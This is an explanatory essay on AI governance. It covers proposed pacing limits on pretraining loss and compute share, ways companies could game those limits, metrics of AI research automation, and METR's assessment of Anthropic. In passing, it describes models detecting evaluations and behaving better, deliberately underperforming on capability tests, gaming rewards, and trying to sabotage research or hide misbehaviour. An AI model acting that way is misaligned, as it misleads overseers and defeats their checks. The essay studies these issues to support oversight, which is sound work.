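The main proposal is for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know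 what they will be. At that level, a model gives the right token a probability of about 50 per cent on geometric average, compared with about 40 per cent for GPT-4o, released in 2024.

The published curve helps explain the urgency. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one.

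OpenAI measured all this on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. The sample is small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Pachocki's post names four weaknesses in the proposal:

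- It is hard to compare companies.
- A loss figure is detached from tests that tell anyone what to do.
- Loss does not reflect advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, meaning how low loss can go. Some text is unpredictable, so it can't reach zero.

Companies' models are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 12 for each. If one company divides the passage into 12 tokens, its model's loss is 1.0. If the other divides it into 16, its model's loss is 0.75, and the model appears much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was not hard. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct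 for the difference, provided both companies used the same text.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

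The first is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. A Japanese news site, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with ability measured on Anthropic's internal index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
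| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The same table also partly supports Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the heavy reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss seems to be informative when models have had similar later training, but it is a poor guide when that training differs, as it did for most of the period in OpenAI's chart. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

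How much progress would a limit on loss leave untouched? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates this from 19 models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, ability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall:

6.9 / 13.3 = 52%

So a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the estimate applies to the leading closed models, and Ivanov is unsure that it does. The estimate also comes from a period without a limit. Under a limit, companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and staff into everything else, which might speed up the other half of progress.

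The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company could manipulate the measure. It could change how it trains a model, or the format of the evaluation, so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan thinks the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. Hiding a model's ability on benchmarks might drive customers away, but they never see the pretraining loss.

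The third is that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because it is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. A model trained with rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developers did not foresee. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is Anthropic's own account, but the predicted shift in effort closely matches Holmström and Milgrom's model.

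Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What auditors would have to check

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example of manipulation. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give the first Z in the sample text a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite.

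That change would be obvious, but a much smaller one would be enough. If a company trained a model to give the right token half its proper probability one time in ten, the loss would rise by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then have a measured loss of 0.75, well outside the range that concerns Pachocki. The company might be able to undo the change later.

Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors to read the training code and the datasets. The auditors might also train the model further to check for abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would still be hard to judge. A company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either could affect the loss.

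Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the same problem from Kaplan's reply. The unused discoveries could leak, or a company could break the agreement, apply them all at once, and return close to the original trend. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

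They still favour the proposal, mainly because they believe AI development should slow down now. A limit would delay progress, even if some of it were recovered later. They expect people to notice the worst gaming, and the companies could then amend the standard. Once in place, the standard could also be extended to cover later training. They call the proposal good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down, and they would like it much more if it also restricted research into better training methods.

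How convincing this is depends on how easily a weak standard can be improved. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks limits on the abilities of finished models are the wrong approach and prefers caps on compute or delays before deployment. Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's post does not say who would decide whether a company had crossed the line. The experience of England's hospitals and China's cities, which reported on themselves for years with little independent checking, suggests that who decides matters at least as much as which measure is chosen.

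### Tests that models have seen or can recognise

Benchmark scores become misleading if the questions get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that it had accidentally mixed several standard benchmarks into the training set, as Gasser and colleagues recount in Issues in Science and Technology. Meta reported similar problems with Llama 2. Some, but not all, of the gains on public leaderboards therefore came from familiarity with the questions.

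Contamination of the training data with test questions would make a model look stronger than it is, so a limit would take effect too early. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is worrying because it can make a model look safer or less capable than it is. According to METR's *Progress Report*, AI systems typically recognize when they are being tested and behave better as a result, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. METR warns that capable models may also deliberately underperform on tests of ability.

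METR is considering more realistic simulations, but is unsure whether they can be made realistic enough. It is also considering tools that examine a model's internals for signs that it has detected a test, and ways for companies to track worrying behaviour in real use. Like Europe's fuel meters, this tracking would record real use, so there would be no test to detect.

Loss may be less vulnerable to deliberate underperformance by the model. A pretrained model assigns a probability to each token directly, without first writing out any reasoning about its situation, so it has less opportunity to work out that performing poorly would benefit it. The company could still manipulate the reported figure.

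### Several measures, regular reviews and expiry dates

Gasser and colleagues argue that any measure becomes less reliable as developers optimise for it, so better tests alone will not solve the problem. They recommend using several measures that constrain one another, reviewing the measures themselves, and giving each an expiry date.

Using several measures can expose manipulation that a single measure would miss. If a company had artificially raised its model's loss to 0.75, later training might still give the model the abilities expected at a loss of 0.68. The mismatch would be a reason to send in auditors, but it would not prove cheating. GPT-4o and o3 had a 22-point mismatch for a legitimate reason, so the auditors would also need to know how much reinforcement learning each model had received.

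The rule for combining the measures matters too. Suppose each of three measures misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, and that their errors are unrelated:

| Rule for stopping a model | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One measure over its limit, no others used | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 22% | 3% |
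| All three | 66% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three improves on a single measure in both respects. In practice, though, the measures' errors are probably related. A model that deliberately underperforms might do so on every benchmark, and a second benchmark would then add little. Loss, compute and records of real use make a better combination because a developer would have to manipulate each in a different way. A regulator could also respond in steps, as American nuclear inspectors do, adding scrutiny when one measure exceeds its limit and ordering a halt only when several do.

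Gasser and colleagues list warning signs that a measure under review is failing: scores suddenly reach the maximum, the best models become hard to tell apart, or gains on a test stop matching real-world results. They want evaluators with different incentives to look for these signs. METR's revisions to its time horizon measure are an example of review in practice, since METR published its own mistake and reported how much difference the correction made.

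The case for expiry dates is strongest for measures that change quickly. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about a hundredfold in two years, so a limit that legislators revisit every two years would be out of date most of the time. Under California's law, a state agency is to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the 10²⁶ threshold stays until the legislature acts. With an expiry date, the threshold would lapse unless somebody showed that it still worked.

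A lapse is also risky because there may be no limit at all if legislators can't agree on a replacement, and companies that would welcome this have a reason to delay. Letting the number expire but keeping the duty to test would be safer, perhaps for every model from a large developer until a new threshold is ready. Frequent replacement also breaks the trend, as METR's two doubling times show, unless evaluators run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Gasser and colleagues give examples of regulators planning for change, such as American rules that let makers of AI medical devices set out future modifications in advance. None of these examples tests whether an expiry date keeps a measure accurate.

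### Publishing trends without a limit

Governments can also measure capabilities without attaching consequences to the results. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models and publishes reports on trends in areas such as hacking and biology, but it has no legal power to block a release. Companies have less reason to distort these results than they would if the results determined whether training could continue. The institute can also change its tests when they become too easy, without amending a law or disrupting an agreement between rivals.

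However, nobody has to act on such a report, including ministers. The institute also depends on companies for access, and they can withhold what they do not want known. For example, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The loss curves that started the argument showed trends that OpenAI and Anthropic had tracked for years to guide their own research, so the companies needed accurate figures. If permission to train depended on loss, later points on the curves would be less trustworthy than earlier ones. A government that adopted such a limit could keep a separate series for comparison, measuring loss on text that no developer had seen and never using the results to make decisions about a company. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) serves a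 similar purpose for American school tests. To keep such a series, the government would need access to the pretrained models, which companies rarely let outsiders test.

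## Measures of AI research inside the companies

Researchers use "AI research automation" to mean how much of the work of building the next model is already done by AI systems. Pretraining loss and time horizons don't measure this, since they describe what a model can do. Governments care about it because regulators could have much less time to respond if a company's AI systems speed up their own development.

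Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks show a lot about what AI systems can do but not how much they are speeding up AI development, so that evidence has to come from inside the companies. The companies seldom publish it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Companies may also want to avoid alarming people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that evidence that AI does research better than human teams could add to public worries about unemployment or losing control of AI.

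Some of the missing evidence is about unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

### Five ways to measure research automation

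Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Some track how much research AI does and how fast AI is improving. Others track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Five of them give a fair idea of the range:

| Metric | What it records | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research | People judge their own speed badly |
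| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, tracked by software | Whether staff now mostly check work that AI has done | An hour of checking may catch nothing |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of all research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | It moves with chip prices and salaries |
| Defects in AI-made work | Share of AI-written code and analyses with faults, grouped by how closely people checked them | Whether oversight is keeping up | It falls when people look less carefully |
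| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Whether the need for oversight is growing | It rises when detection improves |

The capital share is one of the easiest measures to calculate. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75 per cent. If chip prices increase by half, the same computing costs $9 billion and the share rises to 82 per cent, even though AI does no more of the research than before.

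The defect rate is more useful but harder to interpret. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 pieces of code a month, 100 of them faulty, and reviewers find 80 of the faults. The company reports a defect rate of 8 per cent. A year later the systems write 3,000 pieces, 300 of them faulty, and the same reviewers, now rushed, find 90. The reported rate has fallen to 3 per cent, but the number of missed faults has risen from 20 to 210. Anyone who also had the figures for researchers' time would see that each piece of code was getting much less attention, and would distrust the improvement. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics for reasons like this. They would worry most if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions and the defects in its work also increased.

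They want companies to start tracking the metrics now, and governments to build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would only partly protect secrets because there are so few companies. If an agency published a total for three companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the combined figure for its two rivals.

### What Anthropic published in September 2026

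Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on the company's systems, and how the company divides its computing power. The figure that made headlines was that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget).

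A figure like this depends heavily on what counts as leading and on how the work is divided into tasks. Take an imaginary team that completes 80 tasks of one hour and 20 tasks of 16 hours, with AI leading 26 of the short ones:

| Way of counting | Led by AI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 26 | 100 | 26% |
| Tasks, with each AI-led task split into two | 52 | 126 | 41% |
| Hours a person would need | 26 | 400 | 6.5% |

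None of the three is wrong, but a company that changed its way of counting between two reports could make automation appear to rise quickly or hardly at all. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who has already extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research will be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His forecast depends on "leads" meaning the same thing throughout.

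Staff ratings have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, which used an employee survey to argue that the company's models could not yet automate research. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The report had also counted one missing answer as negative, and in a survey of 20 people, one answer accounts for five percentage points. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

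Counts of output avoid the problem of self-assessment but create others. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The proviso matters a lot. In a simple formula where coding and other work contribute equally to research, and only coding has grown, output rises with the square root of useful code:

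√8 = 2.8

If the AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has risen only fourfold and research output has doubled. If it writes four times as many, research output has risen by 40 per cent. If managers began to reward staff for merged code, the number of lines would probably grow for that reason alone.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, so this ratio is a poor measure of how much research the agents contribute, but it is more useful for understanding oversight. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff have built tools to monitor the agents instead. A company could therefore truthfully report that it records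 nearly everything its agents do, even though people read only a small part of it. An oversight measure needs to include both the share of agent activity that is recorded and the share that people read, and preferably how often a check leads someone to step in.

Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow development, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor the numbers. Some of any shift would reflect a real slowdown, which is the purpose of such an agreement, and the evaluators would have to determine how much.

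### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has already tried to check one company's pace of research from the inside. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. The access was unusually deep, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

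METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The calculation behind this used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
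| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two. The lower figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

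METR also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Most of the acceleration therefore seems to come from AI helping people rather than replacing them, and a measure that counts only fully automated work would miss most of the acceleration.

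All of this concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. These qualifications are easily lost in summaries. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding in one sentence, which said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. An official who wrote that number into a rule would be treating an indicator that should prompt further questions as a precise measurement.

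### What readers had to take on trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. Its redactions covered most of METR's best evidence, and it described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

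METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This is perhaps the most important thing a government could learn from the report, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check whether METR considered, for instance, a shortage of chips for experiments. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different team might have drawn a different conclusion from the same documents.

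METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Disclosing this reveals no company secrets and lets readers know which conclusions they cannot check.

An earlier document shows the difference an outside reader can make. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

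Describing an estimate of 1.97 as "not yet 2" is accurate but misleading when the uncertainty runs from well below 2 to well above it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". No law attached a penalty to either threshold, but the company that would have to respond to a crossing was also the one judging whether it had happened.

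Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard, but it needs companies' permission to do this kind of work, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its access. One member of its team had also received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. Chinese cities put similar pressure on the independence of the firms that ran their air monitors by giving them other business.

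EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in mid-October, while METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees workspace and company equipment. Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions. More access lets METR reach better conclusions, but doesn't let anyone else check them. A government could read the evidence in confidence, as Chan and colleagues propose for some metrics. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence.

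METR had also planned to check how Anthropic's computing power was split between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split was one of the three things Anthropic had chosen to publish in September, and it is the measure that campaigners for slower development most want to turn into a limit.

### How relabelling moves the share of computing power

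*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its use of computing power. The company would log every job its chips run, including who started it, which data it used and how long it took. It would convert different kinds of chip to a common unit, then sort the jobs into categories using a mixture of AI and human judgment. It would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check it. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research, 19 per cent on serving customers, 4 per cent on misuse filters and 4 per cent on other research. Another 2 per cent serves customers in ways that feed back into training, and 7 per cent is idle.

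A company that has to lower its capabilities share can do less capabilities research, or it can call some of it something else. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips:

| Work | Chips | First label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | 30,000 | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Experiments on training methods | 20,000 | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Generating training data for a coding product | 10,000 | Capabilities | Product development |
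| Making models follow instructions reliably | 8,000 | Capabilities | Safety |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 4,000 | Safety | Safety |
| Serving customers | 20,000 | Customers | Customers |
| Idle | 8,000 | Idle | Idle |
| **Capabilities share** | | **68%** | **50%** |

The share has dropped by 18 percentage points, although every chip is doing the same work as before. Data for a coding product does serve the product, and a model that follows instructions is safer as well as more useful, so a company can reclassify this work without explicit deception. For that reason, Dean and Larsen count misclassified capabilities work among the problems that worry them most.

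Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that meets three requirements. First, restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction should still do so when companies adjust or reframe their work to fall outside the definition. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

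Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield reject that because they want companies to have a safety-improving use for their remaining computing power, and because selling access to outsiders spreads knowledge of what models can do. They settle for a rule that errs toward counting too much, because they think excusing work that speeds up AI is much worse than counting work that doesn't. They also largely ignore activities that use little computing power, which avoids arguments over small projects.

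Dean and Larsen similarly count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. In the example, both relabelled projects would go back into the total, and the share would return to 68 per cent. But under a tight cap, work on following instructions would compete for chips with training the next model, and a company might well cut the work on following instructions. The definition that is hardest to get around by relabelling could therefore reduce some of the safety work its supporters want, which is why they leave room for safety research that has little effect on capabilities.

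A broad definition also doesn't stop the share from falling when a company's total computing power grows. In Dean and Larsen's example, 66 per cent of computing power goes to capabilities once customer use that feeds training is included. If that company has 100,000 chips and acquires another 230,000, all for customers, its share falls to 20 per cent even though it does as much capabilities research as before. At least for a company that is growing quickly, a limit on the share would need to be combined with a limit on the amount of computing power that goes to capabilities.

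Auditors could check labels by sampling. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If a tenth of that computing power is mislabelled, the chance that at least one bad label turns up is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

If only 1 per cent is mislabelled, a sample has a 26 per cent chance of including a mislabelled case. An auditor who drew a fresh sample every two weeks would almost certainly come across one within a year. Someone would still have to read the description and know enough to dispute the label. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they believe stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. No company has yet tested this under a real limit.

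### Disclosure before limits

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues for starting with audited disclosure alone. Nearly any limit short of switching off the chips would require such disclosure. For example, if a law made companies wait before using a new model for their own research, an inspector could not tell whether a company was complying without knowing what all its chips were doing. Starting with disclosure would also give companies and auditors time to find faults in the logs and argue over the definition before much depended on the results.

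Publishing a percentage does not slow AI development. If METR is roughly right about Anthropic, models will improve as much during a year spent perfecting the disclosures as they used to in two years. Lifland doesn't really dispute this, since he calls disclosure a first step and wants companies to begin slowing down as soon as possible. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by AI systems) by about a year. They expect even that to be insufficient unless a more durable policy follows.

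Measures with no limits attached can still change what people believe. METR's assessment led many readers to expect faster progress, and Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team was among those who had not expected much acceleration. It is much less clear whether the assessment will change what any company does.

A government also takes a risk if it announces future limits without saying how it will set them. If companies expect, for example, to have to halve their capabilities share from its starting level, each gains by reporting a high share now. A company that reports 80 per cent instead of 66 would later have to come down to 40 instead of 33. This is the ratchet effect, which Soviet factory managers also faced. A government that wants an accurate starting figure would do better to fix the definition first and promise not to base any company's limit on what that company reports in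 the trial period.
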